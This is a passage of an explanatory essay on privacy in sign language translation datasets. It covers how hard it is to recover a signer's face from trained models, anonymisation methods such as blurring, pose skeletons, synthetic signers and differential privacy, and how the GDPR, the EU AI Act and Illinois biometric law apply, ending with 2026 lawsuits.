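To find out what a particular signer looks like from a translator trained on all of JWSign, an attacker needs an output that identifies that signer. The texts are Bible verses, so the attacker can't use the signer's name. A verse might work if only one person had signed it, but the model covers many sign languages, and people in several countries may have signed the same verse, paired with the same written text. Searching for an input that produces that verse would at best return a mixture of those signers.

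The number of signers is often much smaller than 1,500, though. Gueuwou and colleagues also trained 36 separate models, each for one sign language and one spoken language. They counted 1,460 signers across 98 sign languages, or about 15 per language, and a verse may well have only one signer in a given language. Even then, the attacker has to know who signed which verse. The obvious place to look is JWSign's index, but it links to the video, so anyone who has the index can see the face without attacking a model.

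*Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale* (2024) introduces DailyMoth-70h, a corpus of more than 70 hours of video from an ASL news page with a single signer, the host, who licensed it to the researchers. They used it in two versions, one with the face visible and one with it blurred. Every sentence in the visible version shows the same person, so an attacker needs no name or index to single out a signer, and any trace of a signer's appearance in a model trained on it comes from the host.

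Training on one signer does little to make the model store the face, because a face that is the same in every clip can't help distinguish one sentence from another. An inversion attack might return the signer's likeness or whatever average face the generator tends to make, and only an experiment could show which. A leak would matter little to this signer, who presents the news in public and agreed to the use. It would matter more if a hospital trained a translation model on confidential recordings of its only staff interpreter and published the model.

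### What frozen features and an unshared model change

The way Gueuwou and colleagues processed the video gives the signers in JWSign some further protection. They froze the parameters of the video network, I3D, so the JWSign recordings could not alter them. Inverting I3D could at most reveal something about its earlier training footage, such as the recordings of BBC interpreters.

The translation model, which did learn from the JWSign signers, received only 1,024 numbers for each stretch of 64 frames, so it can hold no more information about a face than those numbers carry. The researchers also shrank each frame from 720 pixels high to 256. If a signer's head filled a fifth of the picture's height, I3D received a face about 50 pixels tall.

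Freezing the features does not by itself prevent someone from recovering a face. Nguyen and colleagues note that many vision-language models also keep the image network frozen while the language part learns, and their attack then relies on what the language part has stored. It matters more whether the features carry identity. General image networks learn to connect some names with faces, but this copy of I3D was trained to tell signs apart, a task for which preserving a face is less useful. None of these studies measured how much of a face it preserves.

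A useful test would be to train a classifier to identify the signer from the features alone. It would probably have some success, because people move in distinctive ways. A high score would show that information about identity reaches the translation model, but not that anyone could reconstruct a face from it. The model's poor translations don't show that it has stored little about its training clips, because a BLEU score on new clips doesn't measure that.

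As with membership inference, keeping the trained model private protects against face recovery more than the text output or the frozen features do. The attacks on vision-language models and the 27 set-ups that Ho and colleagues re-scored all used the model's parameters. Razzhigaev and colleagues didn't use the parameters, but they needed a score for how close a picture was to one chosen person, and a translation model returns only a sentence. An outsider who can't send the JWSign models a video has no way to search for a face. That protection ends if someone steals the parameters or a later researcher publishes them.

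Recovering a signer's face from these particular models is very unlikely, mainly for the reason that Gueuwou and colleagues put in brackets. Their main reason, that the models only translate signing into text, makes recovery harder but not impossible, and it applies only to the models they trained themselves. They released the loader for others to use, and they describe generating signing from text as an important research problem. A researcher who used JWSign for that purpose would be training a generator, which can reproduce a clip directly. The loader displays a notice about the website's terms, but a university project of this kind could comply with them because they allow downloads for personal and noncommercial purposes.

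## Hiding identity before training

A dataset maker who can't ask everyone in a collection for consent can still try to make them harder to identify. The main options are to blur faces, keep only pose estimates, replace the signer with a synthetic person, or limit how much any one recording can influence the model.

### What a blurred face takes out of a sentence

In most video, the face adds little to the task. A model can recognise somebody chopping onions without seeing who it is, and blurring faces is a widely accepted safeguard for such footage. But in signing, the face carries grammar, such as the raised eyebrows of a yes/no question, and expressions also mark emphasis and negation. Some signs use nearly the same hand movements and are told apart by the shape of the mouth. Blurring leaves head shakes and posture visible but removes the eyebrows, gaze and mouth, so a model has to infer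 what they meant from context.

### Blurred pretraining

Rust, Shi and colleagues measured how much blurring hurts translation in *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale*, the paper that introduced the single-signer news corpus DailyMoth-70h. They propose training in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large amount of uncaptioned web video with blurred faces. The software hides 90 percent of each clip, and the model learns to fill in the missing pixels from the rest, which requires it to learn how signers move. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, captioned set. Signers in that set can appear unblurred if they have explicitly agreed, so only this set has to be small enough for developers to ask everyone in it.

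The largest experiments only partly followed this plan. The researchers had no bigger collection of uncaptioned signing, so they used YouTube-ASL in both stages, together with How2Sign, and blurred every face. Their best model scored 15.5 BLEU on How2Sign, compared with 12.4 for Google's pose-based model. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison shows that blurred video can support a competitive translator, but not how much blurring reduced translation quality.

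To isolate that cost, Rust and colleagues trained four versions of one model on DailyMoth-70h and tested all four on unblurred video.

| Faces in pretraining | Faces in fine-tuning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 28.8 |
| Visible | Blurred | 28.1 |
| Blurred | Visible | 28.2 |
| Blurred | Blurred | 27.5 |

Blurring only the pretraining video, as the researchers recommend, lowered the score by 0.6 points, and blurring everything lowered it by 1.3. These losses are small, and for comparison, flipping and cropping the fine-tuning videos changed the score by 0.4 in another of their experiments. The table gives one score per version with no margin of error, so the exact order of the middle two versions means little.

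The test could overstate how much blurring harms translation, because the models fine-tuned on blurred faces had never translated signing with visible faces before the test. It could also understate the harm, because BLEU counts matching words, and a missed eyebrow raise may change only a question mark. News reports by one presenter also probably contain few questions. The researchers did not examine which kinds of mistakes blurring caused.

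They also checked only that their software had found and blurred the faces, not whether anyone could still recognise the signers. They say that blurring offers no formal privacy guarantee and that nobody should rely on it in sensitive or high-stakes applications.

### Keeping the eyes and mouth

Shester Gueuwou, the first author of JWSign, later worked on a compromise. In *SHuBERT* (2024), Gueuwou, Du and colleagues criticise earlier systems for either using the full face, which compromises privacy, or blurring all of it, which may lose grammatical information. One of the full-face systems they cite is Gueuwou's own. SHuBERT's software greys out the face except for the eyes and mouth, then blurs the whole face region. The model receives this image, a crop of each hand, and the positions of seven upper-body points, but never the background or most of the clothing.

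After pretraining on 984 hours of ASL, SHuBERT scored 16.2 on How2Sign, slightly above the 15.5 of the fully blurred system, which had used 1,054 hours. The two models differ too much in design to attribute the higher score to the eyes and mouth. The researchers looked through the groups of similar images their software had made and found that meaning seemed to matter more than skin colour, gender or glasses. They call this finding preliminary, and it doesn't show how easily someone could identify a signer from the features.

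Masking the training data also does not protect the people who later use the translator. *Toward Real-Time Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (Nguyen Doan, 2026) describes a portable device built on SHuBERT. Its camera sends frames of 640 by 480 pixels to a server, where software locates the face and hands. The server's operator therefore receives ordinary pictures of the user.

Newer work has not settled how much blurring reduces performance at a larger scale. The SHuBERT paper's comparison includes a model trained on about 6,600 hours of video, which scored 21.1, but that model's training data is private. *MoGloss* (2026), a November paper on ASL pretraining, reports that many recent translation projects release no training code or no model parameters, and that their scores often depend on unreleased data. Outsiders can't rerun such projects with blurred faces, so the test on one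 news presenter is still the clearest measurement.

### Skeletons in place of pictures

Many researchers use pose estimates partly to protect privacy. Rust and colleagues object that a large number of accurate facial points amounts to a scan of the face's geometry, which laws such as the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act treat as a biometric identifier. A developer could use fewer points or add noise, but Rust and colleagues expect this to lose even more information than blurring does.

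A skeleton can also identify a signer without detailed facial points. *SG-DiT* (Dai and Sako, 2026) tested this on 684 clips of single ASL signs from WLASL, a public dataset. The clips came from 22 signers with at least ten clips each, and the skeletons recorded the three-dimensional positions of 65 joints and other points, mostly on the body and hands. A classifier named the right signer 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for random guessing.

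The classifier may have learned to recognise recording sessions as well as people. WLASL comes from the web, where one person often films many signs in a row for a dictionary or a course. Software estimates the joints from ordinary video, so the camera's height and distance can affect the skeleton. If clips from one session appear in both training and testing, a classifier can score well by recognising the recording set-up. Dai and Sako don't say whether they kept sessions apart. Training on one day's clips and testing on another's would make the test convincing.

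Two other details make 81.7 percent hard to interpret. Some signers have many more clips than others, so always guessing the signer with the most clips would score above 4.5 percent. The paper also states that no signer appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. A classifier can't identify a signer who was not in its training data, so the identification test must have used a different split, which the paper does not describe.

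Dai and Sako then trained a model to alter the skeletons by adding noise to a movement and rebuilding it. Training rewarded the model for keeping the sign's meaning and penalised it when the identity classifier could still recognise the signer. Afterwards the classifier was right 38.0 percent of the time, over eight times the rate for guessing. A new classifier trained on the altered clips might do better, because the alterations were designed to confuse this one. Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 papers in *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* and found that fewer than 10 percent test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

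Researchers have hidden identity much better in virtual reality. *MoSign* (2026) reports that an existing tool reduced the identification rate among 1,000 users from 88.4 percent to 3.4 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. But a signer's movements need to keep far more detail than a virtual reality user's, because a small change in the hand can produce a different word.

### Giving a skeleton another body

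Moryossef, Sant and Jiang (2024), in *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer*, tried a much simpler method. They scale every skeleton to the same shoulder width, then apply this formula to all points except the hands:

new pose = original pose − signer's first frame + other person's first frame

The first frame, in which the signer should be at rest, represents the shape of the body and face. Subtracting it leaves the movement, and adding a different first frame applies that movement to a different body. The added frame can come from another real signer or be an average computed from about 50 million frames.

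The researchers tested the method on AUTSL, a dataset of 226 Turkish signs. In each row of the table, they trained and tested on the same kind of pose. Random guessing would identify the signer 3.2 percent of the time.

| Body in the poses | Signer identified | Sign recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Average | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| Other signers | 52.2% | 57.3% |

Sign recognition accuracy fell by 16 to 24 percentage points when Moryossef and colleagues hid signers' identities, a loss they describe as slight. They brought accuracy back up to 76.8 percent by training on a mixture of poses and combining the model's predictions for ten different bodies. Ten percent of that mixture was original poses, so it exposed some of the signers the method was meant to hide.

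The identification figures are probably too low. The researchers took a network trained to recognise signs and retrained only its last layer to name signers. A network trained entirely to identify people could use details that the sign recogniser had learned to ignore.

Moryossef and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee anonymity, because the signer's rhythm and choice of signs remain. They point out that removing everything that could identify a signer would also remove the message. They suggest transcribing the signs into written symbols for handshape, location and movement, then generating new signing from the transcript. This would keep only the choice of signs, as a typed transcript of speech keeps the words but not the voice. They have not built or tested this.

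### Synthetic signers and avatars

A skeleton is hard for people to read, so some researchers use it to generate a video of a different person. *ANONYSIGN* (Saunders, Camgoz and Bowden, 2021) extracts the pose from each frame and generates a realistic image of an invented person in the same pose. Using the same appearance for every frame keeps the video consistent.

Saunders and colleagues checked how much meaning their synthetic videos lost by training a translation model on German Sign Language weather forecasts. It scored 13.52 BLEU on the original videos and 13.09 on the synthetic ones. To test anonymity, they blended the looks of two real signers and asked people which of eight real signers the result most resembled. People picked one of the two sources only 10.5 percent of the time, which shows that the invented face doesn't closely resemble the faces it came from. The test didn't measure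 whether a friend would recognise the person whose movements drive the video, and they leave signing style to future work.

Moryossef and colleagues point out that a video made this way hides no more than the skeleton does, because it reproduces everything in the pose. Cartoon avatars, by contrast, often miss facial expressions and handshapes. Rust and colleagues cite research in which signers struggled to understand signing disguised with avatars or artificial faces.

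More recent tools cover other kinds of video. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) generates a new face that keeps the speaker's expressions, and warns that ordinary face swapping can preserve identifying features. It also deliberately keeps age, gender and race, which would narrow the search considerably in a community of a few thousand signers. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) replaces the whole person while keeping the action and the scene, because changing only the face leaves most of the identifying information in place. A replacement that reproduces every movement would still keep the signer's habits of movement.

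### Differential privacy

The methods so far change the recordings. Differential privacy changes the training, and it is the only one of the four options that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The idea is that the trained model should be almost equally likely to turn out the same way whether or not one particular record was in the data. Luo, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Video Activity Recognition*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

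P[M(d₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d₂) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets d₁ and d₂ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible results. The number e is about 2.72. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a model was trained on one clip of the recipe video. Let S be all the models for which the attacker's test is positive. The left side is then the chance of a true positive, and the right side depends on the chance of a false positive. If ε is 1, no test with a 1 percent false positive rate can detect the clip more than about 2.7 percent of the time. If ε is 5, the definition permits a detection rate of up to 99 percent. Real attacks usually perform far below this limit, but at ε = 5 the guarantee alone provides little assurance.

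Developers usually achieve differential privacy by modifying ordinary training. For each example, the software calculates how the model's parameters should change to reduce the error, and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the changes and adds enough random noise to hide any single example's contribution. Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the software keeps a running total of the privacy loss, ε.

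Noise hurts a model less when training adjusts fewer of its parameters. Luo and colleagues tested this at ε = 5 on UCF-101, a set of 13,320 videos of 101 actions. A network trained from scratch was 4.93 percent accurate, while one first trained without privacy protection on another dataset, Kinetics-400, reached 29.15 percent. Adjusting only 110,000 of the pretrained network's 36.4 million parameters raised accuracy to 80.86 percent. The same approach reached 57.49 percent on HMDB-51, a harder set of 51 actions.

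Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on other people's videos. Kinetics is a collection of YouTube clips, and the guarantee does not cover anyone in it. A sign language model pretrained on YouTube-ASL and then fine-tuned privately on a small set of recordings made with consent would likewise protect the people in that set but not those in YouTube-ASL, who were never asked.

Translation would probably suffer more than action recognition, because the model has to produce a sentence instead of choosing one of 101 labels. In the review by Ul Amin and colleagues, differentially private action recognition often scored below 70 percent, while skeleton-based methods reached about 85 percent. Only 10 percent of the papers they reviewed used any formal definition of privacy.

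### One clip, one video or one person

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each clip is a record, ε limits how much one clip can change the model, but a person usually appears in many clips. Removing one clip can change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k clips can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). A guarantee of ε per clip therefore weakens to kε for a person with k clips, and δ also grows.

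YouTube-ASL has about 55 captioned clips per video, so a strong guarantee of ε = 0.1 per clip would weaken to ε = 5.5 for a whole video. The factor by which the data could change the probability of any training result would rise from about 1.1 to about 245. JWSign has roughly 300 clips per signer, so the same per-clip guarantee would weaken to ε = 30 per person, which is no protection in practice.

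*Video-DPRP* (Nken, Mckeever and colleagues, 2025) compresses a video, adds noise and reconstructs a disguised version. Its privacy guarantee covers an even smaller unit, changes to a single frame. At 30 frames a second, the frames on either side show the same person in almost the same position, so hiding what one frame contributed doesn't hide the person, although the added noise may make them harder to recognise.

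Luo and colleagues protect each video as a whole. Their software takes several clips from a video, averages the model changes computed from them, and only then limits the size of the average, so the video counts once no matter how many clips are used. Accuracy was 6.7 points higher with eight clips per video than with one. The guarantee isn't per person, so someone who appears in four of the videos has an ε of 20 instead of 5.

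Developers can apply the same idea to people by limiting the combined influence of everything one person contributed. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests this approach on text and notes that many earlier studies assume each user supplies only one record. For web video, the developer would first need to group the clips by signer, using faces or channels. If the software mistakes one signer for two, that signer gets half the protection. Merging two signers into one doesn't weaken the protection, because the limit then covers both of them together.

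Per-person protection is also difficult when a dataset has few signers. In BOBSL, 39 interpreters each supply on average more than 2 percent of the signing. A model that barely changes when one interpreter's data is removed can learn very little from any of them. Per-person protection is more realistic for collections with thousands of signers, though none of these studies tried it on sign language.

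### Masking and consent

Dataset makers can't mask the videos in a links-only release such as JWSign or YouTube-ASL, so whoever trains on the videos decides whether to blur the faces. To release only masked copies, dataset makers need permission to distribute the videos. Rust and colleagues could publish DailyMoth-70h as files because the host of The Daily Moth had licensed them to do so.

Masking lowers the risk that a stranger will identify a signer, though it helps less against acquaintances. It also reduces what a trained model can reveal about a face, because the model is never trained on the full image.

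Hiding people's identities does not mean they have agreed to the training. A parliamentary interpreter who doesn't want to help train her replacement would object even if the developer blurred her face, since the model would still learn from her signing. A volunteer who signed scripture for deaf viewers may object to his recordings being used to train a model, whether or not anyone can recognise him. Masking can also make it harder to withdraw. If it worked perfectly, a signer who wanted her clips removed could not find them, and neither could the dataset maker.

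Masking is more useful as part of a request for consent. Saunders and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of ASL users by Bragg and colleagues as evidence that people are more willing to contribute videos if researchers disguise their identities. A dataset maker could show signers the blurred or synthetic version, explain who might still recognise them, and let each one choose whether to consent.

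## What the law requires

A dataset maker needs a legal basis for using a recording, even after masking it. The depicted person's consent is one possible basis, and whether it is required depends on the country, the purpose and what the software extracts from the face. European Union law protects any information about an identifiable person and allows its use on several grounds. Illinois, which has the best-known American law on biometric data, protects only a few measurements of the body but requires written consent for those.

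Neither European nor Illinois law supports the JWSign argument that nobody had to ask the signers because there was no privacy risk. In Europe, low risk helps a dataset maker justify using a recording without consent, but its legal duties begin when it downloads the recording, before any trained model exists. In Illinois, a company that scans a face without written consent breaks the law even if the person suffers no further harm, as the state's supreme court held in 2019.

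### Personal data and the grounds for using it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers personal data, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A video of an identifiable signer is therefore personal data, even if it doesn't name them. The regulation's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

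A controller established in the EU must follow the GDPR wherever the depicted people live, so a signer in Ghana may have GDPR rights against a laboratory in Paris. A controller elsewhere must follow it only when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A signer in Paris may therefore have no GDPR rights against a university in Texas that copied her public videos.

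Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Besides consent, a controller can show that the use is necessary for a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or a legitimate interest, whether its own or someone else's. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the GDPR's national regulators, notes that no ground ranks above the others, so using a video without consent is not unlawful in itself. Companies that train on web video usually rely on legitimate interest. Public universities can't use that ground for their official work, so they tend to rely on a public task, which EU or national law must establish.

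The test for legitimate interest has three steps. The controller must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Building a translator for deaf users would qualify, while collecting recordings of signing in case they prove useful probably would not.

The controller must then show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way of reaching the goal. In experiments on news recordings of one ASL presenter, blurring every face in training lowered the BLEU score by 1.3 points. A developer who trains on visible faces would therefore have to explain why it needs those points, or why the result doesn't carry over to other signers.

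Finally, the controller weighs its interest against those of the depicted people. The EDPB puts much weight on what people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include whether the video was public, whether the person has any relationship with the controller, what privacy settings the website offers, and whether the person knows the video is online. A vlogger who posts today might expect AI training, but a child in a relative's video may not know that the video exists. The GDPR requires controllers to give children's interests particular weight. If the depicted people's interests outweigh the controller's, the controller can add safeguards beyond those the law demands, such as an opt-out list that it checks before collecting anything. People can also object later, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

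### Religion, deafness and measurements of the body

The GDPR gives sensitive data stronger protection. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits the use of data that reveals religious beliefs or racial or ethnic origin, data about health, and biometric data used to identify someone. Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions. A dataset maker whose recordings contain such data therefore needs both a legal ground for using them and an Article 9 exception.

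A face on video becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify a particular person or confirm their identity. The definition includes behavioural characteristics, so a pose estimate could also qualify if software can recognise the signer from it. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when the controller uses it for the purpose of identifying somebody. Using a model to translate poses into sentences is a different purpose.

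Software that groups clips by face without attaching names is harder to classify. In its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the EDPB distinguished a shop that sorts visitors by age or sex from one that recognises a returning visitor. It treats the second as identification under Article 9, even if the shop never learns the visitor's name. Gueuwou and colleagues only wanted to count signers, but they did so by working out which clips showed the same person, which is closer to recognising a returning visitor than to sorting by age. How regulators would treat a one-off count for research is unsettled.

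A video can reveal someone's religion or deafness without any face-analysis software. The GDPR counts disability as health information, and a video of someone signing at home suggests that the person is deaf. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data is sensitive if a reader can infer a protected trait from it, in a case where naming somebody's spouse could disclose their sexual orientation. On that reading, most signing datasets contain sensitive data. The objection is that almost every family photograph would then be sensitive too, because it might show a wheelchair or a church wedding. The courts have not drawn a clear limit.

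JWSign, though, reveals sensitive information more directly. Every clip shows someone signing scripture for the Jehovah's Witnesses, and Gueuwou and colleagues list six racial groups among the signers to show how diverse the dataset is.

Article 9 makes an exception for information that the person has "manifestly made public", but this exception is narrow and does not cover all publicly accessible web video. The EDPB notes that public access to data does not by itself mean that the person made it public. In a 2023 judgment against Meta, the Court of Justice required that the person had intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the information available to the general public.

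A deaf vlogger who uploads a video about being deaf probably meets that standard, but the child does not. The scripture volunteer is a harder case, because she chose to appear on camera but the organisation published the video. A separate exception lets religious bodies handle sensitive data about their own members, but they may not disclose it outside the body without those members' consent. The organisation may well have had the volunteer's consent to publish. It is unsettled whether that also means she "manifestly made public" her religion for any stranger's purposes. Even if it does, the dataset maker still needs one of the six grounds.

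### Research and the duty to inform

Under the GDPR, researchers may generally reuse data collected for another purpose, and they can refuse a request to delete it if deletion would seriously damage the research. In return, they must use safeguards, such as keeping no more data than they need and removing names where they can.

For sensitive data, the research exception applies only if a further EU or national law provides for it. Germany, for example, allows research on sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. The same signing project could therefore be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. It is also unclear what counts as research, since a company may describe product development as science. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor backed a proposal for a common definition of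 research, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

A controller that doesn't need consent usually still has to tell people what it is doing. If it obtained the data from someone else, such as a platform or an uploader, it must identify itself to the depicted person within a month and explain where it found the data, why and on what legal ground it is using the data, and how to object.

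The GDPR excuses a controller from informing people when doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. The controller must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information. This exception may cover a dataset from 3,000 YouTube channels. It fits LC-HKSLT less well, because that dataset has only 14 interpreters, all from public briefings, and it fits poorly where an organisation could pass a message to its own translators. The GDPR also requires the information to be easy to understand, and a page of written English may not be easy for a deaf signer in another country.

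### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Gueuwou and colleagues based their case on the belief that nobody could recover a face from the trained model. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data still counts as personal data. In December the EDPB answered that nobody can assume such a model is anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract it.

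A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone will extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. Regulators consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. They take into account the cost and time of an attack, the available technology, what other information an attacker might have, and how the developer released the model.

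Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every depicted person, so a model that has memorised only one vlogger in a collection of thousands would fail. The controller has to supply the evidence. Regulators should examine its documentation, which might cover how it limited the personal data in training and how well the model resisted known attacks.

The statement in the JWSign paper would not meet this standard as written. The fact that a model only turns signing into text does not show that nobody can extract information from it, and the board mentions membership inference as a realistic way to do so. The researchers' stronger reason is that they never shared the models, which limits who could attack them. But the board also wants regulators to consider accidental disclosure and attackers with direct access. The attack studies suggest that recovering a signer's face from these models is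 very unlikely, so the researchers might have met the standard if they had tested the models and documented the result.

Showing that a model is anonymous would not be enough to support the JWSign argument, because the developer would still be liable for any unlawful training. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, and that unlawful training should not affect that use. If the model isn't anonymous, a second company that deploys it should check whether the first one trained it lawfully.

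The opinion also excludes special category data, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. That is the most pressing issue for signers. The opinion guides regulators, and courts can still disagree with it.

### Scraping faces for recognition databases

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The ban covers images from the internet and CCTV, and it targets products like Clearview's face search. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

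Most video datasets fall outside the ban. The law firm Freshfields describes a facial recognition database as a searchable collection that lets a computer match a face against existing profiles. Collecting sign language clips to train a translation model doesn't create one. The ban also doesn't cover searches for one particular person's face or the scraping of other biometric data, such as voice samples.

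Law firms summarise the rules on training data differently. Freshfields lists face databases used solely for training or testing AI among the exclusions from the ban. But CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives, as an example of banned conduct, a company that collects millions of social media photographs without consent to train face recognition models. Both firms are summarising the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which exclude training data only if nobody identifies the people in it. That condition may reconcile the two summaries, but a company that trains a face recognition model on scraped, unnamed faces is still in an uncertain position, because the training includes grouping pictures by person.

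A dataset that is lawful under the AI Act when one team releases it can later become part of a banned system. If a company ran face recognition over a links-only dataset and added the results to a searchable gallery, the ban could apply to that company. A dataset outside the ban can still be unlawful under the GDPR.

### The proposed changes to European law

The EU is considering changes that would make training without consent easier. The Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act is already in force, but the changes to data protection were still proposals in early December 2026.

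The main proposal would state in the GDPR that a controller may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest. By early June, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had deleted the clause, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council restored the clause as Article 88bis in the position it adopted on 21 October, which it announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

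Commentators disagree about how much the clause would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, argues that it confirms what many companies already do, with the balancing test still in place and a right to object in every case. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that it would make nearly all use of personal data for AI lawful, because companies' interests would typically override people's rights. They differ on whether a controller would still have to prove that its interest outweighs the depicted person's, or could start by assuming that it does. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor told legislators in February that the clause was unnecessary.

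A second proposal would, according to Cornelißen, let developers train on data that contains sensitive information incidentally, but not set out to collect it. A developer who found such information would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception seems a poor fit for sign language datasets. Web scrapers may pick up health information by accident, but people who build these datasets deliberately look for signers, many of whom are deaf. In a corpus like JWSign, religion is also present in every clip.

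White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the definition of personal data. The Council added a rule that pseudonymised data, which has had names and other direct identifiers removed, would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A company that received only skeletons, with no web addresses, might then fall outside the GDPR, while the dataset maker who kept the addresses would still be covered. The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in a September 2025 judgment.

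The Council needs Parliament's agreement to change the law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) reports that members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl reports that Germany voted against the Council's text with Austria and Estonia, while noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters. Rudl's account is fuller and includes Germany's reasons.

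### Illinois and written consent for face scans

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a recorded person's rights depend largely on the state. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. The identifiers it protects are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting one, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and must get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

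The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes photographs. A company can store a picture of someone's face without asking, but it needs a release to scan the face's geometry. Companies have argued that scans made from photographs should also be excluded, but federal judges in Illinois have mostly rejected that argument since a 2017 ruling against Google.

The act also covers a scan only if it can identify someone. In 2024 a federal appeals court decided a case about people who had no Facebook account but appeared in photographs that others had uploaded. The court accepted that the act protects such people, which matters for anyone who appears in a friend's video. It still ruled for Meta, because the evidence showed that the numbers Facebook had computed from their faces could not identify them. Part of that evidence was that nobody could reconstruct a face from the numbers. This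 would be difficult to show for many current systems, because attacks can rebuild recognisable faces from stored embeddings.

The act doesn't apply to state and local governments, including public universities, or to financial institutions covered by federal banking privacy law. Federal judges have dismissed claims against several private universities because handling student loans brings them under that law. The relevant conduct must also have taken place mostly in Illinois. In 2022 a judge in Seattle rejected a claim over Microsoft's download of Diversity in Faces, an IBM dataset of about a million Flickr photographs with measurements of the faces, because too little of the conduct had happened in Illinois.

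Other states give people in recordings less control. Texas also requires consent before a company captures face geometry for commercial purposes, but only the state's attorney general can sue. California's privacy law, which covers large businesses, lets people opt out of the sale of their data but does not require consent in advance. It excludes much information that people have made public, though it still covers biometric information that a business collected without their knowledge.

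### Four lawsuits from 2026

Several American lawsuits in 2026 concern training on recordings, but they involve different people and laws. The one closest to a depicted person's situation is about Meta's camera glasses. In March, buyers sued Meta in a federal court in California, alleging that it had marketed the glasses as designed for privacy while contractors viewed and labelled recordings from the glasses to develop AI (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). The complaint drew on a Swedish newspaper investigation in which workers in Kenya described seeing intimate footage.

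On 31 August the plaintiffs added bystanders to the suit, meaning people who never wore the glasses but appeared in someone else's recordings (Law360, *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*). They argue in the amended complaint that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". Meta disputes the allegations and said in September that it would fight them. If the court reaches the bystanders' claim, its ruling could affect anyone who appears in someone else's video.

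In another suit, Facebook and Instagram users accuse Meta of harvesting their facial data to train AI models, in breach of the Illinois act. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that by 10 November Meta had urged a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss the case. Meta argues that the plaintiffs can't show that it used their particular photographs, and that it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. The first argument raises a real difficulty, since membership tests can't reliably prove that a company trained on one person's pictures. Only the company's records could settle the matter, and plaintiffs usually get access to those only if the judge lets the case proceed. Accepting the second argument would give one of the world's largest holders of photographs an exemption that has helped universities. The judge's decision will be an early sign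 of how far the act applies to AI training.

According to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (12 October 2026), Illinois resident Cesar Padilla uploaded selfies to Grok, the chatbot from SpaceX's AI division, and asked for images such as a professional headshot. In a lawsuit, he alleges that Grok captured and kept faceprints without written consent. Because he uploaded his own pictures, the case may decide what counts as a face scan without settling anything about people recorded by others.

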